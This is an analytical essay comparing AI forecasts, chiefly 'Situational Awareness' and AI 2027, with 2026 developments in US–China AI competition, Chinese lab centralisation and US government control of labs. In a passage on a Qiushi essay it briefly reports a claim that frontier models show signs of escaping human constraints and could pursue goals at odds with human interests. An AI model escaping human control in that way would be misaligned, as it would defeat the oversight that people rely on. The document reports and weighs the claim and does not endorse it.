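"Situational Awareness" predicted that open models would fade because frontier labs had stopped publishing their best methods. Aschenbrenner expected algorithms to improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2. A developer cut off from two years of secret improvements would therefore need ten times as much compute to train an equally good model. Open developers would fall behind, and so would China if the US protected its labs' secrets.

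Two years later the best open models, most of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed models, so a government that wanted near-frontier AI could download it. At Aschenbrenner's rate, four months of algorithmic progress is equivalent to only about 1.5 times as much compute.

The failed prediction is weaker evidence against his policy advice than it first seems, because the labs never adopted the strict security he called for. Chinese developers may have kept up partly because secrets leaked, as he warned they would. They also had American models to distil. DeepSeek's published work is better evidence against him, because it shows that outsiders can invent important methods themselves, which security at the American labs can't prevent.

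A defender could also reply that the best models are still closed, and that a lead of a few months could be decisive once AI speeds up AI research. This claim is much weaker than the original. Secrecy would then give the US a short head start, which matters only if the country uses those months well, whereas Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead long enough to leave room for caution.

The best open models could also fall further behind if more Chinese labs stop releasing their strongest models openly, even if those labs remain just as capable. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary, and Alibaba had already offered its Qwen3-Max only through its own servers in 2025.

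### Could policy secure a lead of 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic's May 2026 paper argues that America leads China by "at least several months" and could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It says China has stayed close through smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. It predicts that if Washington closed these routes, China would not match the models American labs released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. If Washington left them open, Chinese models would be at most a few months behind, and cheap enough to win much of the world market.

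Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, as it does in its account of distillation. Its proposals would limit the chips its Chinese rivals can get, cut off their access to its models and promote American AI abroad.

The paper does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation gives a similar range. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China. The calculation assumes that compute and algorithms each improve by a factor of 3.2 a year, as in "Situational Awareness", for a combined improvement of about tenfold a year. If Chinese labs had the same algorithms as American ones, having one-eleventh of the compute would put them about 12 months behind. If their algorithms were as far behind as their models, the lag would be about 25 months.

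The same calculation with a fivefold compute shortage, which the AI Futures Project assumed for the present, gives a lag of 8 to 17 months. Most measured lags are about 8 months or less, so Chinese labs already do better than the calculation predicts. A US lead of 12 months or more would probably require both a larger gap in compute and much less copying.

Two months after the paper appeared, Kimi K3 made some people doubt that the US still had a lead to extend. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with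 U.S*. Judged by the ECI and hacking tests, this was an overstatement. Even so, K3 came from a lab that, by Anthropic's argument, should have struggled.

### Chinese labs in late 2026

By November the American measures were having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Z.AI had missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation. The new US rule on chips in foreign data centres could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models three or four times its size. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power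 abroad.

If Moonshot released models yearly instead of every six months and nothing else changed, its average lag would grow by about three months, because its best model would be six months old on average instead of three. The lag would still be shorter than Anthropic's 12 months, though the slower research behind those releases could add more.

China also does not depend on one lab. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with a changing group of dozens in China. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at its release in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro took the lead in April 2026, and Moonshot regained it with K3 in July. Alibaba remained a contender with its Qwen models. When one lab is late, another can keep the national lag short, but a shortage that affects all of them removes much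 of this protection. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes such a shortage, of both chips and access to American models.

The detailed lag estimates for K3 date from July, before OpenAI released GPT-6. The next Chinese flagship models will be the first trained under the tighter rules. Their scores against the newest American models will test Anthropic's claim better than anything published in 2026.

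## The forecast of a single state-run Chinese AI project

A government whose labs are short of chips could take the chips from several companies and give them to one. In AI 2027, China does this for DeepCent. Without this transfer, DeepCent could not come close to OpenBrain's compute and would have no single secure site to protect it from American sabotage.

### The steps in the forecast

In the story by AI Futures Project, China's leader begins nationalising AI research in mid-2026. The government first requires AI companies to share information. Over the next year this arrangement grows into a collective, led by DeepCent, in which the country's best researchers share algorithms, data and chips. The state also builds the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at Tianwan, a nuclear power plant on the coast of Jiangsu province. The zone has a very large data centre, offices and guarded housing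 where the researchers will eventually live.

The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute from the start, and over 80 per cent of new chips go to the zone. The zone holds 40 per cent of China's compute by February 2027 and 70 per cent by December.

These figures leave very few new chips for anyone else. If China's stock grows as fast as the world total in Dean's compute forecast, about 42 per cent of the chips it has at the end of February 2027 will have arrived since mid-2026. The zone would need about 94 per cent of those new chips to hold 40 per cent of China's stock, unless China also moved older chips there.

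The zone also needs a lot of electricity. Dean assumed about 700 watts per H100e for 2026. On his figures, the zone has about 1.9 million H100e, which would need 1.3 gigawatts. Huawei's Horinger campus uses about three times as much power per H100e, which would bring the zone's needs to 4 gigawatts. Both figures are well above Colossus 2's 946 megawatts.

Dean expected China to devote 90 per cent of its compute to developing AGI by the end of 2027. That alone would not centralise China's AI development, because its companies could each commit that much and remain rivals. Dean expected Google to devote the same share of its compute to AGI with no government in charge.

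### Four meanings of centralisation

The word covers at least four different policies, and a government can adopt any of them without the others.

| Policy | What it involves | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State funding | The state or its companies invest in AI developers | Growing quickly |
| State direction | Officials set research goals, or decide whom researchers may work with and what they may export | Strict controls on people and foreign deals, little sign of control over companies' research |
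| Pooling of chips | Many owners' chips work for one project | National monitoring and a shared marketplace, but no single user |
| Merger | Rival companies, or their best researchers, join one organisation | None known |

The forecast depends mostly on Chinese labs merging and pooling their chips. State money could buy more chips, but it would not combine several labs' chips into one project.

### State money in AI companies

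DeepSeek's funding is the clearest example of growing state investment. In October 2026 The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* revealed who had funded the company's second round, and Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relayed the details. State investors supplied about 27 per cent of that round, up from 2 per cent of the first, and 19 per cent of the two combined. These percentages imply that the first round raised about 50 billion yuan.

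| Investor | First round, billion yuan | Second round, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker, and its chairman | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith, a venture capital firm | 3 | 7.5 |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 |
| All state investors | About 1 | About 28 |
| All investors | About 50 | 105.5 |

Nearly all the state money in the second round came from state-owned businesses, such as the insurer China Life. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that China Mobile and China Telecom were in the registration records, alongside Tencent and several private funds.

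The investment gave the state little formal control. In the first round, every investor except the national AI fund had to put its money into an entity held by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and give up its voting rights. The fund has supplied only about 1.3 per cent of the money across the two rounds. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported in June that Liang was leading the funding himself, which kept him in charge.

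State-backed investors also joined a $3.5 billion funding round for Moonshot, one of DeepSeek's main rivals, according to Forkast. A government preparing to merge the two companies would not need to finance both separately. Forkast also reports that DeepSeek plans to list on the Shanghai stock exchange in the second quarter of 2027. In the scenario, DeepCent is by then absorbing the last of its competitors.

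The Chinese state can also control a company without owning shares in it. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

### State direction of research

Chinese governments have planned AI research for years, though usually through many institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a national AI development plan that mobilised ministries, research institutes, local governments and private companies, with the science ministry coordinating them.

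Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that this planning is becoming more centralised and that AGI is one of its top priorities. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry have backed since 2020. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes another state-backed project, in which a state research institute, Huawei and a local development zone in Wuhan aim to build AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings, with plans to extend it nationwide.

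Both projects show that parts of the Chinese state want AGI and will pay for research on it. But they are separate projects in separate cities, and neither has taken over the companies that train China's best models. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the overall arrangement "managed pluralism", which fits this evidence better than a single programme does.

### Security measures for AI labs

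The state's control over AI companies has grown most in security. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) reports that since September some of their spouses and children have needed approval too, even for short holidays. China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. The new limits are not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether they cover every restricted employee's family. Officials reportedly plan to add more names.

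A broader regulation that took effect on 15 September allows exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

Officials have discussed going further. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes meetings where the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A single anonymous source said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the existing national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Reuters could not establish whether or when any of the restrictions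 would take effect.

Measures like these are weak evidence that a government is planning a secret national project, because it would also want them if it only wished to stop rivals from hiring Chinese researchers or buying Chinese start-ups. They restrict where researchers may travel but leave them working for competing employers. In the CDZ, by contrast, China cuts the data centre off from outside networks and divides the work so that few people know all of it.

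Many Chinese labs also publish their model weights, so there is nothing to steal once a model is released. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts thought the rules might soon change. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed keeping the most sensitive models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. Such a rule would matter more than the travel limits, because China would then have secret models to protect.

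### A national computing network

China is also trying to join up its data centres. At a conference in Shanghai in July, officials and engineers presented a plan to unify the country's computing resources in one grid. They expect this to take decades. Zhang writes that customers are meant to draw on the grid as they draw on electricity (*National computing grid to become 'public utility'*, 2026).

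Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a network of eight national hubs, ten clusters and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. A national platform is connecting computing services in 31 provincial-level regions. It has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers.

This only partly resembles the pooling in AI 2027. The platform helps many customers find spare capacity, whereas in the scenario most customers lose capacity to a single one. The locations also differ. Chinese planners are putting computing in regions such as Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang to use their wind and solar power, while in the scenario it is concentrated beside one nuclear plant on the coast.

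The network could still make pooling easier later. The industry ministry can now monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), so officials who wanted to requisition chips would know where to find many of them. The article also reports that China Mobile, a state-owned company, is building gigawatt-scale computing parks. If one of these parks were filled with AI chips and reserved for one lab, its power capacity would be close to the lower estimate of the zone's needs.

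DeepCent could also do some of its work on dispersed chips. A large training run is easiest at one site, but thousands of AI researchers could run smaller experiments in different data centres. China could therefore give one lab half the country's chips without building anything like the CDZ, though it would have many more sites to secure.

### The companies still compete

At least seven Chinese developers were training their own large models in 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. In October, The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry had joined them, and compared the three to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

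These companies compete with each other and release models on their own schedules. DeepSeek and Moonshot each held the lead for a time in 2026. Most of the funding is still private. Technology companies supplied about 42 per cent of DeepSeek's funding over the two rounds, more than twice as much as the state.

In March 2026, traders on a prediction market also thought nationalisation unlikely, giving it about a 9 per cent chance by late 2026. That price is weak evidence about a secret project, since traders can collect only on an event that becomes public.

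### Why China might still centralise

The main reason for this forecast is China's shortage of compute. If seven developers shared 12 per cent of the world's compute equally, each would have 1.7 per cent, and they would use some of it to repeat one another's experiments. A single project could have nearly all of the 12 per cent and run each experiment once. New American limits on rented chips have strengthened this argument since the scenario appeared.

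Security is another reason for a single project. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials are deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. One well-guarded lab would be easier to defend against such attacks than seven commercial companies with different networks and thousands of staff, although it would also give attackers a single target.

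Export limits on Chinese AI could lead to a national project even if nobody in Beijing planned one. Chinese labs now learn a great deal from each other's published methods and weights. If the government stopped publication to keep this knowledge from foreigners, the labs would also lose access to each other's work. The obvious remedy would be a closed system for sharing results, which is how centralisation begins in AI 2027.

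China has succeeded with secret state projects before. It tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and launched a satellite in 1970. But the engineers in those programmes did not work for private companies with shareholders and paying customers, and they knew from foreign examples that their goal could be reached. An AI project would have to take people and chips from successful businesses to build something nobody has built yet.

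### Why it might not

Competition between China's AI developers, which Lin (2026) calls brutal in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, has kept the best Chinese models within months of the American frontier despite the shortage of chips. It also protects the country against one lab's mistakes. If seven labs each had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding an important new method in a given year, the chance that at least one would find it would be 79 per cent. A merged lab could keep seven teams, but a single group of managers would decide which of their ideas to drop.

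Centralisation would also hurt local governments, which have put money and land into AI companies, research institutes and data centres. Beijing's city government backs its own AGI institute, and Wuhan's development zone has a different project. Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang want data centres to buy their wind and solar power. Sending nearly every new chip to Jiangsu would leave all of them with idle or outdated sites. The central government could overrule them, as it often does, but it would need a strong enough reason to accept these losses. In the scenario, it accepts them because China's leader comes to believe in AGI.

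### Signs of a hidden project

A site as large as the CDZ would be very hard to hide. Satellite images were enough for Cottier and Bye to measure Horinger, which has less than a twentieth of the CDZ's capacity. Even a site with 5 per cent of the compute that the scenario gives China at the end of 2026 would be about three times the size of Horinger.

A smaller project, or one spread over ordinary data centres, could easily go unnoticed. Analysts might detect it by comparing the number of chips that Huawei and Nvidia supply to China with the number that known companies use. A large and growing gap would suggest an undisclosed customer. But smuggling makes both totals uncertain, so this method would probably miss a project with less than a tenth of the country's chips.

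Changes among researchers might be easier to see. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals. Analysts should suspect a state-run Chinese project if leading scientists from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all stopped publishing and left their companies within a few months. They should also be suspicious if DeepSeek cancelled its stock-market listing without explanation, or if rival labs began to use the same unpublished methods.

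Delayed releases are a less reliable sign of a state project. If Chinese labs were giving up their chips to one, their new models would come out late. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is late, but the tighter American restrictions are enough to explain that. Delays would be stronger evidence if they happened while China's supply of chips was rising.

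## Whether China's leaders see AGI as a race to win

The single Chinese project in AI 2027 depends on the General Secretary changing his mind. He has long distrusted software companies, but in mid-2026 hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he commits the country fully. Aschenbrenner made a similar assumption in "Situational Awareness", expecting an extraordinary Chinese effort once the Party took AGI seriously.

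### Belief, goal and budget

"Racing for AGI" can refer to what a country's leaders believe, what they aim to do, or what resources the country commits. The belief is that someone will build AGI within a few years and that the first country to have it will gain a lead that others cannot close. The aim is to build AGI first, and to put this ahead of other uses of the same chips and researchers. The resources are the money, chips, electricity and people the country actually commits to the attempt.

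| What a state has | How this could happen |
|---|---|
| Belief only | Leaders expect AGI soon, doubt that anyone could control it, and seek an agreement to prevent it |
| Goal only | Leaders name AGI in a national plan because it is prestigious, while ministries fund other things |
| Budget only | Companies buy huge numbers of chips to serve customers, and could also use them to train AGI |
| Belief and goal, but no budget | Leaders want to win but cannot get enough chips |

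In AI 2027 China acquires all three within months. Evidence for one of them is therefore only partial support for the scenario.

### What Xi and the planners have said

Xi Jinping's words carry the most authority in China. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that AI was a "new engine of world economic growth" and should be a "trusted tool for humanity" that always stays under human control. When he described China's progress, he named the AI Plus programme, smart devices and manufacturing, but not AGI. However, he also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", which suggests he may see AI as more than an ordinary tool.

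Xi was speaking to foreign guests, and he offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and several new cooperation centres. A leader seeking their support has little reason to say he intends to win a race. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, read his attendance as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. Analysts cited in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) linked his warning to a familiar Chinese account of what the country lost by falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. That history gives Chinese leaders a strong motive not to fall behind again, but the motive applies to any major technology, not specifically to AGI.

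Domestic plans are better evidence of what the leadership wants officials to do, because ministries and provinces have to carry them out. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus plan in August 2025. Its main targets are for adoption, and provinces can meet them with existing models. The plan calls for adoption of new-generation devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

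China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 covers the whole economy and ranks above AI Plus. According to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), the leadership uses the plan to promise "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on semiconductors, and to give high priority to robots and other "embodied AI". The promise of extraordinary measures is the language of a national emergency, but it concerns chips rather than AGI.

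Officials of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, explained their part of the plan at a press conference on 3 November 2026. National Business Daily's *How to respond to the risk of AI replacing jobs* (2026) quotes two deputy heads of the commission's department for innovation and advanced technology. Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, and trial schemes that let companies test products under looser rules. He wanted developers to report safety incidents, and he discussed job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots. Ren Zhongbao expected the output of new "pillar industries" to double to over 10 trillion yuan by the end of the plan. Ren promised to use a "whole-nation system" to make breakthroughs in core technologies, and said the commission had helped choose 136 major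 projects for putting new technology to use.

Wang and Ren speak for a powerful agency, but they rank far below the Politburo. Their agency also manages the economy, so they would probably talk about industry and jobs whatever Xi had privately decided about AGI. Their statements are good evidence that Beijing wants wide adoption, but much weaker evidence that adoption is its only goal.

### The warning in Qiushi

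On 16 November, the Party's official theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

The warning is a single sentence at the end of a list of dangers that includes deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan gives much more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, the slowness of international rule-making, and the unnamed states that impose export controls. The essay proposes that countries build trust by starting with uncontroversial subjects, such as weather warnings and disaster relief, but it does not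 propose that anyone slow down.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his reading and two reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

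Sheehan's claim is about the journal's standing, and neither objection refutes it. An official who raises the subject in a meeting can now cite a Party journal. But the essay does not show that Xi believes the warning, and other official statements were different only two months earlier. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that China had dismissed American alarm as "fearmongering" and that Beijing worried more about people using AI to tear society apart.

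It is also unclear whether the essay strengthens or weakens the case for a race. In AI 2027, an intelligence explosion turns a lead of a few months into a decisive one, so a leader who thinks such an explosion is possible already accepts part of the case for racing. But that case also assumes that the winner would control the result, and Qing Yuan warns that perhaps nobody would.

### The case that Beijing wants a tool

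Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, gave the clearest statement of this view to a House committee in April 2026. He testified that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI but want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services. He said China is instead racing to make models cheaper, spread them more widely and build them into physical machines.

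Chan's best evidence is where the state directs its effort. Robots and other embodied AI are a priority in the five-year plan and a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Beijing can evidently organise a crash programme, but the one Chan describes, which he compares to the Manhattan Project, aims to make China largely self-sufficient in semiconductors.

In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) similarly conclude that Beijing treats AI as "industry and infrastructure". Their evidence is that China deploys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with another 27 under construction.

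However, port cranes and factory robots compete very little with AI labs for advanced chips. A government could automate its ports and pursue AGI at the same time, so successful automation is weak evidence about its AGI ambitions. Chan also attributes China's approach partly to policy and partly to shortages of chips and capital, and he says that Chinese labs pursue efficiency largely out of necessity. To that extent, the labs' work reflects their limited resources, and their government may want more than they can now attempt.

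### The case that China is racing anyway

Johnson presents the main opposing view, that AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy, citing state-backed research institutes as part of the evidence. This view has some support at the top of the Party. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen most senior leaders, called on officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean AI with many uses, such as a chatbot. Translating it as "AGI" suggests that the Politburo meant the kind of AI OpenAI is trying to build, whereas translating it as "general-purpose AI" makes the statement consistent with Chan's account.

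Talk of competition is easier to find. In September, Zhou Li (2026) wrote in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* that every major country is trying to seize the commanding heights of AI, and compared the latest Chinese and American models benchmark by benchmark. But the essay introduces AI as, first of all, an advanced tool for raising productivity. Chinese writers can therefore treat AI as a contest between nations without thinking that the goal is AGI.

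Chinese companies provide stronger evidence of a race. Chan accepts that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and notes that Chinese labs are working on programming and long tasks for AI agents, the abilities a lab would need to automate its own research. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the idea of AI that improves itself "very plain". If such work succeeds, China will be in a race even if its government did not intend to enter one.

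This suggests that the founders want AGI while the Party wants growth. jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies take AGI seriously but do not yet think much about superintelligence. A founder with those views would expect AGI to be an excellent product with a very large market, but would not necessarily share the belief that drives both governments in AI 2027, that whoever has it first will gain lasting power over everyone else.

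The founders' spending plans are still well below the scenario's budget. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 37 times Alibaba's annual figure.

### Why spending reveals so little

Low spending would be good evidence against a race if China could easily have spent more. It could certainly have supplied the electricity. Klaassen and McDonald estimate that Chinese electricity demand grew by roughly 600 terawatt-hours in 2024. The Centralized Development Zone in AI 2027 would use about 35 terawatt-hours a year, or 6 per cent of that growth, even at 4 gigawatts, the higher estimate of its needs.

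Beijing could also have afforded the chips. At Dean's price of about $23,000 per H100 equivalent, the zone's 1.9 million would cost $44 billion, or $70 billion with the 60 per cent that the AI Futures Project estimates export controls add to Chinese costs. That is about half of the new venture capital fund. But China could not buy enough advanced chips, and this shortage would limit its government whether or not it wanted AGI.

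Other Chinese behaviour is similarly hard to interpret.

| What China does | Why, if its leaders want AGI first | Why, if they want an economic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Its labs make models more efficient | They lack the chips for larger ones | Cheap models spread faster |
| Its labs publish model weights | They gain users and outside improvements while they are behind | More businesses adopt AI |
| The state builds a chip industry | It removes the main obstacle to AGI | It protects the economy from sanctions |
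| The state promotes robots | An AGI could direct them | Factories become more productive |
| Xi agrees to talks on AI with Washington | Talks might slow the leader | Talks make accidents less likely |

An observer can learn little from the behaviour in the table about whether Beijing is racing for AGI. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that it is. She also thinks the probability of seeing everything in the table is 80 per cent if Beijing is racing and 95 per cent if it is not. After seeing it all, she should lower her estimate only to about 27 per cent.

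A merger of China's leading labs would be far more informative. If an analyst gave it a 40 per cent chance by now under a race and a 2 per cent chance otherwise, seeing one would raise her estimate of the chance of a race from 30 to 90 per cent, and seeing none would lower it to 21 per cent. AI 2027 forecast a merger that has not happened. Its absence is evidence against a race, but a government could want AGI and still prefer competing labs.

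The timing of China's chip programme is limited evidence of when its leaders expect AGI. Few analysts expect Chinese chipmakers to catch up before the 2030s. A leader who thought AGI would arrive in 2027 or 2028 could not wait for them and would have to concentrate the chips already in the country, whereas one who expected it in the late 2030s could sensibly build factories first. China's current priorities are thus compatible with a long race, but they fit poorly with the scenario, in which its leaders suddenly decide to race.

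### Why official texts can mislead

Chinese leaders have good reasons to play down any race. If they announced that they meant to reach AGI first, American officials would find it easier to justify tighter export controls, and Xi's appeals to cooperation would be much less persuasive to developing countries. Chinese institutes and local officials have the opposite incentive, because a project described as AGI may attract more money than one described as better software.

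Diplomats may also adopt a term without sharing the belief behind it. When Donald Trump replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The reply was a courtesy to a president who had just met Xi and should not be counted as a Chinese statement about superintelligence.

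The same caution applies to the talks between the two presidents, because a government can ask for talks and still want to win. In AI 2027, for example, China asks for arms control while it is racing and behind. According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a “safety valve”* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. After they met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the November meeting is short and adds little detail.

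Domestic plans are harder to fake than speeches. Thousands of officials use AI Plus to decide what to fund, and a plan that concealed its real purpose would misdirect much of their spending. But this argument applies only to goals that need many officials to cooperate. Beijing could leave a small secret project, or a decision Xi had shared only with his closest advisers, out of its published plans without harming the rest of the economy.

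### How the leaders might change their minds

Scientists and other intellectuals influence how China's leaders see AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, drawing on Sheehan's work, describes how they help frame policy before officials write it. The essay also notes that the state constrains and prods Chinese companies, but that they do not simply carry out its orders. The founders' interest in AGI could therefore reach the Party through advisers, scientific institutes and official journals.

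During 2026, ideas that could persuade a leader to race for AGI appeared in the Party's own publications. In January, *People's Daily* (2026), the Party's main newspaper, printed a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The commentator remarked on how enthusiastically people talked about AGI. By November, *Qiushi* had published its warning about an intelligence explosion, which could also persuade a leader to race but gave a reason to fear the outcome.

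In AI 2027, hawks persuade Xi, and China changes course within months. This is more plausible in China than it would be in most countries, because Xi could redirect ministries and state companies without first winning a public argument. Outsiders would probably see such a decision in how chips were allocated before they heard it in a speech. If a large new supply of Nvidia or Huawei chips went to a single lab's research while hospitals, factories and cloud customers waited, Chan's account would be much harder to defend. If the chips went mainly to those customers even after the shortage had eased, the scenario's account of the leadership would look wrong.

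## Government control of US labs, in the scenarios and in 2025–2026

China's leader can redirect a company with an order, but an American president usually needs the company's consent or a law, and the company can sue. In both main scenarios, Washington still takes charge of frontier AI by 2027 or 2028. The actual US government intervened in 2026, though mostly with tools that are not in the scenarios and for different reasons.

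### Forms of control and the powers they need

Government control can range from seeing a model early to owning the company that made it. The table lists these forms from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | What the government gains | Legal power it needs | Place in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing | Early knowledge of what a model can do | None, if the lab agrees | AI 2027, February 2027 |
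| Contract with security terms | A say in how a supplier protects its models | Procurement law, which binds only labs that want the contract | AI 2027, February 2027 |
| Security clearances | A say in who works on a model | A contract that demands them | AI 2027, May 2027 |
| Outside audits | An independent check on the lab's own reports | None if the lab agrees, otherwise a statute | Only safety tests that the lab arranges itself |
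| Licensing | Power to block a release or limit who uses a model | A statute, such as export control law for foreign users | None |
| Joint management | Seats on the body that runs the lab | The lab's consent, for example in a contract | AI 2027, October 2027; "Situational Awareness", 2027 or 2028 |
| Seizure of data centres | Computing power for the lab it favours | The Defense Production Act (DPA), read broadly | A contingency plan in AI 2027, August 2027 |
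| Nationalisation | Ownership of the lab | An act of Congress | Officials in AI 2027 consider it and wait |

A stronger form of government control can be legally easier to establish than a weaker one. Officials could help manage a lab that agreed to this by contract, but they would probably need a new law to force an annual audit on a lab that refused one. Nationalisation faces the highest legal barrier. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

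### Aschenbrenner's government project

In *IV. The Project*, from Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He wrote that the labs would agree to this more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

He did not think the government had to own the labs. He compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government. On the scale above, this is joint management with heavy public funding.

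His main reason was security, since he thought no private company could withstand all-out Chinese espionage. He also thought it unacceptable for a chief executive to command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. In his view, competing companies would be unlikely to give up part of their lead to solve safety problems, and only a government could enforce limits on other countries' projects. He expected a shock to persuade officials. It might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, or the discovery that China had infiltrated the labs.

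Aschenbrenner expected Washington to do too little for a long time and then a great deal at once. The US had responded this way before. In early March 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down. Einstein warned Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. Situational Awareness would therefore lead readers to expect a slow start in 2026, which makes its forecast hard to refute before the end of 2028.

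### AI 2027's route through one contract

The government in the AI Futures Project's story moves in smaller steps, mostly by changing OpenBrain's contract with the Pentagon. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to defence and security officials, who care most about its hacking skills. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A memo lists options for the president, up to full nationalisation. His advisers from the technology industry reply that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he only adds security requirements to the contract.

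After the theft, the government uses the same contract to require everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some who sympathise with AI safety and might leak. In October the White House expands the contract again to create the Oversight Committee, which includes several government employees alongside the company's leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

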